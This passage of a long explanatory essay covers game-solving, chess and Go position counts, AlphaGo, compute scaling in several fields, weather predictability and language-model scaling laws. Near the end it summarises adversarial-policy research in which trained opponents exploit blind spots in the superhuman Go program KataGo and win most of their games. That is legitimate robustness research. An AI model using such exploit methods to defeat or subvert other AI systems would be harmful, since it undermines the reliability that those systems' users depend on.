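Solving chess doesn't require listing all of its roughly 10^120 games, just as solving the Korean tour didn't require listing every route. The size of that number therefore doesn't show that chess is beyond the reach of every possible computer, even though it happens to match Lloyd's estimate of the operations that the observable universe could have performed so far. Perfect alpha-beta pruning would cut 10^120 to about 10^60, which is still far more than the number of positions.

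Shannon put the number of chess positions at roughly 10^43. The modern estimate, 4.8 × 10^44 with an error of less than one percent, comes from Tromp (2025), *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*. Tromp defined a set of 8.7 × 10^45 arrangements that includes every legal position and drew two million of them at random. With help from other programmers, he then found that a real game could reach about one in 18 of them.

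### Endgame tables in 2026

Chess is already strongly solved for positions with few pieces. An endgame table gives the result of each position, worked out backwards as in checkers. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for up to seven pieces, counting kings and pawns, as revoof announced in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*.

There are 4.2 × 10^14 chess positions with seven pieces and 3.8 × 10^16 with eight, about 90 times as many. Lichess' *Op1* describes a partial eight-piece set that is available online. It covers positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn block each other's way to promotion. These are only 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions, but about half of the eight-piece endings that people reach in real games. The files take up 63 tebibytes (about 69 trillion bytes).

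In May 2026 de Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, released a program that can build any eight-piece table on ordinary hardware. His first two tables covered six knights and a king against a lone king, and four knights against two rooks. The second took less than six hours, but the largest tables are about 50 times bigger. The complete set has 2,520 tables and would fill 1.5 to 2 petabytes (a petabyte is 10^15 bytes). De Man does not expect anyone to finish it before the end of 2030, and thinks the main problem is storing and sharing the files.

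A full chess board has 32 pieces. There are about 10^28 times as many legal positions as eight-piece positions, which is 93 doublings. If storage doubled every two years, that would take 187 years.

### What solving chess would take

A weak solution would need far fewer positions. The proof for checkers examined about N^0.68 positions, where N is the number of positions in the game, and the proof for Othello examined about N^0.65. Applying these exponents to chess gives a rough estimate of 10^29 to 3 × 10^30 positions. The table assumes 1,000 operations per position, which is plausible for a simple program, since Edax needed only about 80 clock cycles per position. The last column uses *GATE*'s ceiling of 2 × 10^38 operations a year for all the computers on Earth.

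| Positions or games examined | Number | Operations | Time at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of all legal positions | 2 × 10^22 | 2 × 10^25 | a few microseconds |
| Same exponents as checkers and Othello | 10^29 to 3 × 10^30 | 10^32 to 3 × 10^33 | 16 seconds to 8 minutes |
| Every legal position | 4.8 × 10^44 | 5 × 10^47 | 2.4 billion years |
| Every game in Shannon's estimate | 10^120 | 10^123 | 5 × 10^84 years |

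The computation in the second row is well within physical limits but far beyond present computers. At the energy efficiency of an H100, it would take as much energy as humanity now uses in seven weeks to four years. It equals 200,000 to 6 million training runs the size of Grok 4's. If the largest computations kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size between 2033 and 2035. However, AI chips are designed to multiply tables of numbers and are poorly suited to this kind of search.

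Two games are weak evidence for an exponent, and chess may well be harder. The checkers database covered one position in 13 million, so the forward search soon reached it. The seven-piece chess tables cover about one in 10^30, and chess, unlike checkers, doesn't force players to capture. Schaeffer and colleagues expected chess to remain unsolved for a long time without new technology. Takizawa thinks chess could be the next major game to be solved, but that this may take theoretical breakthroughs as well as faster computers.

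Chess could also be easier to solve than its size suggests. *Gardner's Minichess Variant is solved* (2013) proves that chess on a 5×5 board is a draw. By the paper's estimate, the search is about as large as the one for checkers, yet the proof is short enough for a person to check by hand. Most of the work was done on ordinary laptops.

A strong solution would need a result for every one of the 4.8 × 10^44 positions. At one bit per position and one bit per atom, the memory alone would weigh about 5 × 10^19 kilograms, roughly 1/1,500 of the Moon's mass.

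### Beating people without a solution

Shannon wanted a machine that played chess about as well as a good human, and never proposed to solve the game. He suggested looking a few moves ahead and then estimating who was winning. His rough formula counted a queen as 9 points, a rook as 5, a bishop or knight as 3 and a pawn as 1, with small corrections for weak pawns and the number of available moves. *Competitions, Controversies, and Computer Chess* quotes a description of the best chess algorithm's play at the time as "aimless".

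Programs built on this idea overtook the best humans at all three games. In checkers, Schaeffer's program Chinook narrowly lost a title match in 1992 to Marion Tinsley, who had lost only three games between 1950 and 1991. Tinsley withdrew from the 1994 rematch because of illness, so nobody knows which of them was better. By 1996, eleven years before checkers was solved, Chinook was much stronger than any living player. In 1997, 26 years before Takizawa's proof, the Othello program Logistello won all six games against world champion Takeshi Murakami.

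Also in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), Deep Blue's endgame tables covered five pieces and some endings with six. It examined about 200 million positions per second. In three minutes it could examine about 4 × 10^10, or roughly one in 10^34 of the legal positions in chess.

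## Go: too many positions to search, yet mastered

Deep Blue combined a very fast search with a formula for scoring positions. That approach did not work for Go, and computers needed almost two more decades to beat the best human players. When they did, they examined far fewer positions than Deep Blue had.

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones of their colour on the empty points of a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a string, and the empty points next to a string are its liberties. A player who fills a string's last liberty captures it and takes it off the board. A player may not place a stone that recreates an earlier position. Players may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. The player who occupies or surrounds more points wins. White gets some extra points, called komi, because Black moves first.

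### Counting the positions

Each of the 361 points can be empty, black or white, which gives 3^361, or about 1.7 × 10^172, arrangements. Most are illegal, because every string of connected stones must have a liberty, which is an adjacent empty point. On a 2×2 board, for example, there are 3^4 = 81 arrangements. The 16 that fill the board leave no liberties, and in 8 others two enemy stones surround a single stone, so 57 are legal. For the full board, Achim Flammenkamp estimated from random samples in 1992 that about 1.2 percent of arrangements are legal, or 2.09 × 10^170.

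John Tromp, who also estimated the number of chess positions, announced the exact figure in January 2016. It has 171 digits and is about 2.08 × 10^170. (Written in base 3 and laid out on a board, the number is itself an illegal position.)

Nobody could have counted the legal positions on a full-size Go board by checking arrangements one at a time. In 1994 the largest board counted this way was 4×5, with 1.8 billion legal positions. A week of computing would have been enough for 5×5, but 6×6 would have taken more than 10,000 times as long. Tromp and Farnebäck (2016), in *Combinatorics of Go*, describe a far better method, which fills the board one point at a time and keeps track only of the border between the filled part and the rest. The program records the colour of each border point, whether a stone there already has a liberty, and which of the stones without liberties are connected. If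 two partly filled boards have the same border, the same ways of filling the remaining points make them legal. The program therefore stores only how many partly filled boards lead to each border, and updates these totals with every new point.

On a board with a single row of n points, the method reduces to one line of arithmetic:

L(n) = 3L(n − 1) − L(n − 2) + L(n − 3).

The first three values are 1, 5 and 15, so a row of four points has 3 × 15 − 5 + 1 = 41 legal positions, and a row of five has 113. Another 95 steps give about 10^44 positions for a row of 100 points, close to the number in chess.

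The full board has up to 363 billion kinds of border, so the count took on the order of 10^15 additions. The team split the work into nine independent parts, which ran from March to December 2015 (Shotwell, 2016, *John Tromp and the Big Numbers of Go*). Each part calculated the remainder when the answer is divided by a different large number, and the nine remainders together determine the answer. The computation took over 250,000 processor-hours. Tromp told Vice that each extra line on the board requires five times the memory, time and disk space. Checking every arrangement would have taken 3^37, or about 5 × 10^17, times as long for 19 lines as for 18.

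Go has far more possible games than positions. Even the 2×2 board, with 57 positions, allows 386 billion games. For the full board, Tromp and Farnebäck proved that the number of games lies between 10^(10^48) and 10^(10^171). The upper bound holds because a game cannot repeat a position and a typical position offers fewer than 361 choices.

*A Googolplex of Go Games* (Walraet, 2016) raised the lower bound on the number of possible Go games to more than 10^(10^104). In its construction, stones in one part of the board encode a number that is never repeated. While those stones are there, the players can do anything elsewhere without recreating a position from an earlier number, and then they move on to the next number. Nobody plays like this, and a common estimate for normal games is 10^800, which assumes 400 moves with 100 choices each.

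### What exhaustive search would need

The table shows the first square board on which Go has more positions than each of several quantities from earlier sections.

| Board | Legal positions | First board to exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 7×7 | 8.4 × 10^22 | positions in checkers, 5 × 10^20 |
| 8×8 | 9.9 × 10^29 | positions in Othello, 10^28 |
| 10×10 | 9.6 × 10^46 | positions in chess, 4.8 × 10^44 |
| 14×14 | 2.1 × 10^92 | atoms in the observable universe, 10^80 |
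| 16×16 | 4.8 × 10^120 | Lloyd's 10^120 operations since the Big Bang |
| 19×19 | 2.1 × 10^170 | |

A 15×15 board has 1.1 × 10^106 positions. At one operation per position, the matter in the observable universe could have examined them all within Lloyd's figure of 10^120 operations. The standard board has about 2 × 10^170 positions, too many by a factor of 2 × 10^50. If the computing power used in training runs kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, a single run would reach 2 × 10^170 operations after 205 years, but it would have passed Lloyd's figure 72 years earlier.

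Solving Go would not require examining every position, just as solving checkers did not. The board sizes that people have already solved give some idea of how many positions a proof can skip.

### Small boards

In *Solving Go on small boards* (2003), van der Werf, van den Herik and Uiterwijk used a program based on alpha-beta search to solve every square board up to 5×5. On the 5×5 board, Black starts in the centre and wins all 25 points. In *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009), van der Werf and Winands extended the results to boards of up to 30 points, although for the 3×10 board they could prove only that Black wins by at least 6.

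Black's best result changes erratically with board size. Black takes the whole board on 5×5 and 4×7 but wins by only 4 points on 5×6 and 2 on 4×4. Human analysts had often been wrong about such boards. According to a post in the forum thread *Largest solved go board?*, the computer's proof for 5×6 contradicted every earlier human solution.

An improved version of the program solved the 5×5 board in 14 minutes by examining 603 million positions. For the 5×6 board, which has five more intersections, it examined 214 billion positions, about 350 times as many, to prove only that Black can win by at least 4 points. If N is the number of legal positions, these searches examined about N^0.76 and N^0.81 positions, counting repeat visits, compared with N^0.68 for checkers and N^0.65 for Othello. On the standard 19×19 board, the Go exponents would give 10^129 to 10^138 positions, and the checkers and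 Othello exponents would give 10^111 to 10^116.

A pattern seen at 30 points may not hold at 361, and a cleverer proof might be much shorter. But even the lowest figure would take more than 10^72 years at *GATE*'s ceiling for all the computers on Earth.

Progress on exact solutions slowed after 2006, when most researchers turned to programs that play well without proving anything. In *Revisiting Coexistence by Seki (雙活) in the Game of Go (圍棋)* (2024), Müller described a University of Alberta project that was still trying to solve the 6×6 board. Other researchers work on versions with simplified rules, such as the one in *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (2024), in which Black must capture every white stone.

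The result of perfect play on a 7×7 board is probably known, but it has not been proved. KataGo, a free program that plays far better than any human, has generated large opening books for small boards. They indicate that Black wins by 9 points on 7×7 under Chinese-style scoring. The main lines hardly changed as the book grew fiftyfold, and the developers suspect that most of them are perfect play. On 8×8, deeper analysis overturned several important lines. On 9×9, KataGo's analysis leaves it unclear who is winning as early as the second move in some lines, and an update in February 2026 changed the evaluation of various lines from a draw to a win or a loss.

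### Robson's proof

J. M. Robson proved in 1983 that deciding who wins from a given Go position, on a square board of any size, is an EXPTIME-complete problem. EXPTIME is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps, where n is the length of the input and p(n) is some polynomial, such as n² or n³. A complete problem is in the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

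Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that some problems in EXPTIME have no polynomial-time method. Go on boards of any size is at least as hard as every problem in EXPTIME, so no such method can play it perfectly from every position. This conclusion, unlike one based on NP-hardness, does not depend on whether P equals NP.

Robson's proof describes how the work grows as boards get larger, so it does not give a number of steps for the 19×19 board. It applies to the hardest positions, which may never occur in a real game, and assumes the traditional ko rule, which forbids only an immediate return to the previous position. Because the proof is about perfect play, it sets no limit on how well a program can play.

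### Why chess methods failed

A chess player has about 35 legal moves at each turn, and a game lasts about 80 turns. In Go the figures are about 250 and 150. With perfect alpha-beta pruning, searching 4 × 10^10 positions per move, as Deep Blue did, would let a program look about 13 turns ahead in chess but fewer than 9 in Go.

Scoring the positions at the end of the search was an even bigger problem. In chess, adding up the values of the pieces gives a rough idea of who is ahead. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on their surroundings. A large group may be doomed because of a move that neither player will make for another 50 turns, and a single stone across the board may save it. Silver, Huang and colleagues note in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) that alpha-beta search had produced superhuman play in chess, checkers and Othello but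 had not been effective in Go.

The number of positions only partly explains why Go was difficult for computers. A 9×9 board has fewer positions than chess, yet early programs that used neural networks to score positions on small boards reached only a weak amateur level.

### Monte Carlo tree search

A half-finished game of Go is hard to score, but a program can easily score a finished one by counting points. It can therefore judge a position crudely by playing, say, 1,000 quick games from it to the end, choosing moves for both sides more or less at random. If Black wins 600, the position gets a value of 0.6 for Black. Programs that relied only on these trial games, called rollouts, played at a weak amateur level.

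Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, uses the results of earlier rollouts to decide where to look next. It builds up part of the game tree by repeating four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the program follows the most promising moves until it leaves the part of the tree it has already built.
2. It adds the new position to the tree.
3. It estimates the value of that position with a rollout.
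4. It goes back along the path and updates the average result of every move on it.

Good moves soon have better averages, so the program spends most of its time on them. It must also try other moves now and then, in case a good one had bad luck in its first few rollouts. With enough rollouts the estimates approach the true values, but a full-size board requires far more than any computer can run. By 2015 the best such programs had reached strong amateur level. One of them, Pachi, ran 100,000 rollouts for each move.

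### AlphaGo

AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, added two neural networks to this search. A policy network estimates the probability that a strong player would choose each legal move, which reduces the number of moves the program has to consider. A value network estimates who will win from a given position, which reduces how far ahead the program has to look.

DeepMind first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games between strong human players. It predicted the human's next move 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best earlier system. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and training made the winning side's moves more likely. The improved copy beat the original in over 80 percent of games. It also won 85 percent of its games against the Go program Pachi without looking ahead.

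To train the value network, DeepMind had the improved policy network play itself and recorded the winners. The first attempt used many positions from each game, and the network memorized results instead of learning to judge positions, because successive positions differ by only a stone or so and share a winner. DeepMind then used one position from each of 30 million games. The trained network was nearly as accurate as rollouts played with the improved policy network, using 1/15,000 of the computation.

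During a game, AlphaGo chose which move to explore by adding two numbers:

Q + c × P/(1 + N).

Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability from the policy network, and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. The factor c sets how much the program explores. (The full formula also makes c grow slowly as the search goes on.)

Suppose c is 1. Move A has P = 0.4 and an average of 0.52 after 9 tries, while move B has P = 0.3 and an average of 0.45 after one try. A scores 0.52 + 0.04 = 0.56 and B scores 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, so the program explores B even though A's average is better. If B's average is still 0.45 after that try, its score falls to 0.55 and the search returns to A. A move with a tiny P rarely gets a first try.

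AlphaGo valued each new position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one fast rollout. This worked better than using either alone. When its search time ran out, it played the move it had explored most often.

AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs while running on one machine with 48 ordinary processors and 8 graphics processors. In October 2015, a larger version with 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. This was the first time a program had beaten a professional on the full board without a handicap. In March 2016, an improved version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1.

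Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. AlphaGo chose its positions well and judged them with neural networks, which take several orders of magnitude more computing to run than a traditional scoring formula. Examining fewer positions therefore does not mean it used less computing.

### Learning without human games

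*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the next version, AlphaGo Zero, which started with random moves and learned only from playing itself. It used a single network to choose moves and evaluate positions, and it used no rollouts.

Its training relied on search usually finding better moves than the network suggested. For every move in a practice game, the program ran 1,600 simulations guided by the network. The developers then adjusted the network so that its initial suggestions matched the search results more closely and it predicted the winner more accurately. The improved network made the next searches stronger, which produced better examples to learn from.

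After three days and 4.9 million practice games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. It ran on 4 of Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. The chips for the version that beat Fan Hui drew over 40,000 watts, many times more than AlphaGo Zero's. DeepMind (2017) attributed the drop in power use first to better hardware and later to better algorithms.

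The search covered very little of the game tree. With 250 choices per turn, there are 62,500 ways to play the next two moves, so 1,600 simulations cannot cover them all. Assuming 200 moves per game, the 40-day training run examined about 10^13 positions, or one in 10^157 of all possible positions. When the network played without any search, choosing the move with the highest probability, its rating was only slightly below that of the version that beat Fan Hui.

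In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), Silver, Hubert and colleagues generalized the method beyond Go and applied it to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess.

Anyone can now run a program of this kind. ELF OpenGo, an open program, won all 20 of its games against four top professionals. KataGo's first version overtook it after training that would have taken a single 2017 data-centre graphics processor 513 days. Improvements by KataGo's developer made it learn several orders of magnitude more efficiently than ELF OpenGo. Volunteers were still contributing computing power to train KataGo in 2026.

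### The forecasts and the atoms

The AlphaGo paper says that experts had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away. It cites a 2000 survey of computer games by Jonathan Schaeffer, a 2002 review of computer Go by Martin Müller, and a 2014 Wired article about the game "that computers still can't win". AlphaGo first beat a professional in 2015, so "at least a decade" was literally correct in 2000 and 2002 but badly wrong in 2014.

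Sceptics had often been right until then. The chess programming wiki page *John Tromp* lists a 2011 article about a bet on computer Go that Tromp won by four games to nil. The slow improvement of existing programs was good evidence about future progress as long as the method stayed the same. Faster chips helped AlphaGo, since training its networks took a great deal of computing, but a forecast based on chips alone would also have missed the change. The policy and value networks made each examined position far more useful, and no trend in hardware showed when someone would get them to work.

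A popular explanation for Go's difficulty was that it has more positions than there are atoms in the universe. Norvig quotes this from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, whose own program had just shown how little the number of positions has to do with playing well. The comparison is a sound argument against exhaustive search, and even an understated one, since a 13×13 board already has about as many positions as there are atoms. But strong play requires only that a program pick better moves than its opponent, which human players had always done without listing positions.

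In Go, similar positions often call for similar moves, so a network trained on millions of positions can give good answers for positions that were not in its training data. The comparison also leaves out this similarity, as if positions were as unrelated as the keys of a good cipher.

### Strong but not perfect

Nobody knows who wins on the standard board with perfect play, or what komi would make the game a draw. AlphaGo Lee beat a world champion but was still very far from perfect, since it later lost 100 straight games to AlphaGo Zero.

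Top human players also make many mistakes. In *Alphago and solving Go* (2017), a mailing-list discussion, Brian Sheppard estimated that players of the highest rank make about 12 errors per game, though he added that other assumptions would give other numbers. He based this on an estimate that Black wins 53 to 54 percent of games between such players. He assumed that Black has the theoretical win, and argued that Black would win far more often if the players made only one error per game on average.

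Some of the programs' errors are much worse than that. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to find weaknesses in KataGo. Training them took less than 14 percent of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponents won more than 97 percent of their games against KataGo when it was searching deeply enough to be superhuman, yet they lost to human amateurs. Human experts could learn the strategy and consistently beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

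More search reduced the problem, but the best of these opponents still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. KataGo's developer then added examples of such games to its training. This made successful attacks harder to find, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new opponents could still be trained to beat the updated versions. One won 56 percent of games against a version from May 2024 that examined about 65,000 positions per move.

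A weak solution like the one for checkers would rule out such defeats. KataGo's strength comes instead from training on positions that arise when it plays itself, and an opponent who plays strangely enough can lead it into positions for which that training prepared it poorly.

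## How much ability each tenfold of computing has bought

Chess and Go programs have played rated opponents for decades, so we have a long record of how much stronger they became with more compute. A few other fields have similar records. We can use them all to test the ability premise, that more compute keeps bringing more ability.

### Five fields on a logarithmic scale

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compiled records of performance and computing power for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the improvement that went with each tenfold increase in computing power.

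| Field | Measure of performance | Change per tenfold increase in computing | Share of the variation that the line explains | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | +242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | +246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | average temperature error | −0.33 °F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | match with the real shape, from 0 to 100 | +6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
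| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in exploratory offshore wells | +43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The Elo system predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings. A player rated 242 points above an opponent should score about 80 percent.

In all five fields, each further step of the same size took ten times as much computing as the one before. The US weather agency, NOAA, cut the average error in its three-day temperature forecasts from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017. On the fitted line, removing one more degree of error would take a thousand times as much computing. Thompson and colleagues warn that once chips stop getting cheaper, each step will also cost ten times as much as the one before, and few buyers will pay for many of them.

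How slow this progress looks depends partly on the scale, because ratings climb slowly and steadily while the odds of winning climb fairly steeply. Elo is logarithmic, with 400 points corresponding to tenfold odds of winning. An extra 242 points therefore multiply the odds by four, and doubling the computing raises them by about half.

The figures for protein folding and oil have weak support. Thompson and colleagues went through about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract the amount of computing used from only five. For oil they had usable data from only one company, BP. Its success rate at a given level of computing was falling by 14 percentage points a year as the easy sites ran out, while its computing grew by 70 percent a year, which at the fitted rate would add about 10 points a year. These large, opposite trends ran through the same years, so estimates of their separate effects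 are fragile.

### What improved alongside computing

Algorithms improved during the same years that computers got faster, so a line fitted to computing alone includes the gains from both. Chess programs gained an average of 38 Elo points a year while their computing grew tenfold about every seven years, or roughly 270 points per tenfold increase. The fitted line would look much the same if steady improvements in algorithms had supplied half the gain.

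Thompson and colleagues argue that computing is still a real cause of better performance, because engineers test its effect directly. NOAA's engineers can take a calculation that normally has to finish in one hour, let it run for two, and see whether the forecast improves. Before Deep Blue beat Kasparov, its designers expected each tenfold increase in speed to add about 200 Elo points.

But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study which found that a modern chess program on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose processors to do that. The two findings are compatible because more computing makes a given program play better, while better programs have greatly reduced the computing needed to reach a given strength. In Go, where AlphaGo brought an abrupt change of method, computing accounts for only half the variation in playing strength.

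### Weather forecasts gain a day per decade

*The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction* (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015) found that forecasts three to ten days ahead had improved by about one day per decade. A six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. NOAA's computing grew by about half each year, or roughly 60-fold per decade, so if that growth was typical, each extra day of forecasting took about 60 times as much computing.

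Much of that computing went into finer grids. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how the air in each affects its neighbours. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes gives eight times as many. Between 1979 and 2016 the European weather centre, ECMWF, reduced the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres to 9. If their height shrank in proportion, that change alone implies about 13,000 times as many boxes.

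Forecasters also learned to use better data. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has few weather stations, were clearly worse than those for the northern hemisphere until about 1999. Bauer and colleagues say the southern forecasts caught up because of a new method of feeding satellite measurements into the models.

Why does so much effort buy so little extra range? Part of the answer is simple arithmetic. Suppose that a forecast starts with an error e, that the error doubles every T days, and that the forecast is useless once the error reaches E. The useful range is then

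t = T × log2(E/e).

If forecast errors double every T days, halving the initial error extends the forecast by T days, however small the error already is. Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, gives a doubling time of about three days for errors in the position and strength of large storms. At that rate, a starting error a thousand times smaller would add about 30 days. Exponential gains in precision give linear gains in range, just as exponential gains in speed give linear gains in the size of problem a brute-force search can solve. The range still has no ceiling if the error can be halved indefinitely.

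### Lorenz's ceiling

The meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued in 1969 that there is a limit to how far ahead the weather can be predicted, because errors at small scales double faster than errors at large ones. Errors in a single cloud grow faster than errors in the storm that contains it, and errors in the eddies inside the cloud grow faster still. Errors at each scale then spread to the next larger one. This is the original meaning of the butterfly effect, in which the flap of a wing eventually changes the path of a storm.

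Palmer illustrates the argument with a model that forecasts seven days ahead from perfect observations, so its errors come only from whatever is smaller than its boxes. Halving the boxes pushes those errors down to a smaller scale, where they double twice as fast. The first halving therefore adds only 3.5 days to the forecast, the next adds 1.75, and so on. The table also shows the computing required, which increases eightfold with each halving.

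| Box width | Computing | Forecast range (days) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km | 1 | 7 |
| 5 km | 8 | 10.5 |
| 2.5 km | 64 | 12.25 |
| 1.25 km | 512 | 13.1 |
| 10 m | about 1 billion | 13.99 |
| no smallest size | unlimited | 14 |

After a billionfold increase in computing, any further increase could extend the forecast by ten minutes at most. This ceiling is a far stricter limit than logarithmic growth. Only a forecast with zero initial error would escape it. Palmer notes that nobody had proved whether the equations of fluid flow behave this way.

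The two-week figure for weather forecasts predates Lorenz's argument. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. At that rate, an error doubles 2.8 times in two weeks and grows sevenfold. If the doubling time were fixed, halving the initial error would add five days to the forecast. Two weeks became a ceiling only when combined with Lorenz's claim that small errors grow faster.

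Meteorologists widely accept that claim, but Lorenz's 1969 model has more critics. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection is that it uses equations for two-dimensional flow. Vonich and Hakim add that it leaves out friction and the temperature contrasts that drive storms. Later simulations that include these processes still point to a limit on how far ahead weather can be forecast, though a somewhat higher one. In one, cutting today's initial errors tenfold extended useful forecasts for the middle latitudes to only about 15 days. In others, errors levelled off after 17 days in the middle latitudes and after more than 20 in the tropics.

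### AI models and the two-week limit

AI weather models learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere some hours ahead, without solving the equations of fluid flow. They repeat this step to forecast further ahead. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier estimate that forecasting from past data would require about 10^30 years of records. A figure of that size is right for a method that needs a past state of the whole atmosphere nearly identical to the present one. It does not apply to methods that learn from similar cases, just as the number of possible positions in Go does not limit programs that learn this way.

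ECMWF began issuing AI forecasts in 2025. For most variables, their errors are 5 to 15 percent lower than those of its physics-based model, according to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) puts the AI models' lead in forecasting large-scale air flow at about a third of a day, or roughly three years of progress at the historical rate.

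The AI models achieve this with far less computing. TechSpot reports that NOAA's new AI model produces a 16-day forecast with 0.3 percent of the computing the agency's physics-based model needs, not counting training. According to the trend line Thompson and colleagues fitted, cutting computing that much would have made three-day temperature forecasts about 0.8 °F worse.

The saving is slightly smaller than it looks, because the AI models still depend on the older ones. ECMWF uses physics-based methods to turn observations into the starting conditions for its AI forecasts. Its AI models also work on a coarser grid, with boxes 31 kilometres wide instead of 9, and tend to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones.

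Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to challenge the two-week limit. They compared its forecasts for 2020 with the actual weather. Because a computer can calculate the derivatives of the model's operations, they could work out how a small change in each starting value would affect the forecast's error. They then adjusted the starting conditions slightly in the direction that reduced the error, and repeated this many times.

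The adjustments were no larger than ordinary errors in measuring the atmosphere, but they reduced the error of ten-day forecasts by 86 percent on average, and by at least 77 percent in each of the 732 forecasts. In a smaller set optimized over 32 days, forecasts of large-scale pressure patterns stayed useful for 27.5 days and kept some detectable skill for 33.

Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the weather it predicts. Vonich and Hakim claim only that such starting conditions exist, which would be impossible if small errors always ruined a forecast within two weeks. They conclude that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather.

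The adjustments may also have compensated for faults in GraphCast itself. When Vonich and Hakim fed the same starting conditions to another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error after four days fell by 21 percent, compared with 62 percent in GraphCast. Part of the difference has technical causes, such as Pangu-Weather's finer grid, but Vonich and Hakim accept that the adjustments correct errors in both the data and the model.

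AI models may not be able to test Lorenz's argument at all, because they lack the butterfly effect. In an experiment that Palmer describes, Tobias Selz and George Craig made the difference between two starting states a thousand times smaller. In a physics-based model the small differences grew very quickly, as Lorenz's theory predicts, but in Pangu-Weather they did not. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) found the same failing in four newer AI models that forecast probabilities.

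Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained AI models to run the weather backwards. Friction and mixing destroy information about the past, so a physics-based calculation run in reverse becomes unstable almost at once. Their AI model still reconstructed the previous 6.5 days of weather with useful accuracy, compared with 9.1 days for its forecasts.

They attribute this to training data that leave out small, fast motions. The AI models learn the average effect of these motions on large-scale weather but don't reproduce how quickly errors in the small motions grow. The version of Pangu-Weather that advances in 24-hour steps stayed useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect, while the version with one-hour steps behaved more like the real atmosphere and stayed useful for only 2.0 days.

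Long-range skill in a model without the butterfly effect is therefore weak evidence that there is no limit to how far ahead the weather can be forecast. Vonich and Hakim can answer that their forecasts matched the real weather and not just another run of the model. A forecast of that length made without knowing the outcome could settle the matter, but nobody yet knows how to find the right starting conditions in time.

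### The scaling law for language models

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its training compute grows. Scaling laws of this kind have the form

L(C) = L₀ + (C₀/C)^α.

L is the error of a model trained with compute C, and C₀ and α are constants fitted to the data. L₀ is the error that no model could remove, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other term is the reducible error.

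Kaplan and colleagues took L₀ as zero and found that α was about 0.05. To halve the reducible error, a developer must then multiply the compute by

2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million.

At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, that takes 8.6 years. The result is sensitive to how much of the error is reducible. In the 2022 study behind the Chinchilla rule, DeepMind estimated L₀, the irreducible part, separately. The study's constants imply an exponent of about 0.15 for the rest, so halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute, or less than three years at the same growth rate. In both cases, as in the other fields, equal improvements require multiplying the compute.

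The error in these laws measures how poorly the model predicts the next token. It is the average of the natural logarithm of 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over a text of 1,000 tokens, even a reduction of 0.01, which looks negligible on a graph, makes the correct continuation e^10, or about 22,000, times as probable.

A smooth error curve does not show when a model will acquire a particular ability, because the error is an average over all kinds of text. The answers to sums, for example, make up a tiny share of that text, so a model could learn arithmetic with hardly any effect on its overall error.

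Long tasks add a second complication. Suppose that a task has 100 steps and that a mistake in any of them ruins the result.

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole task |
|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 90% |

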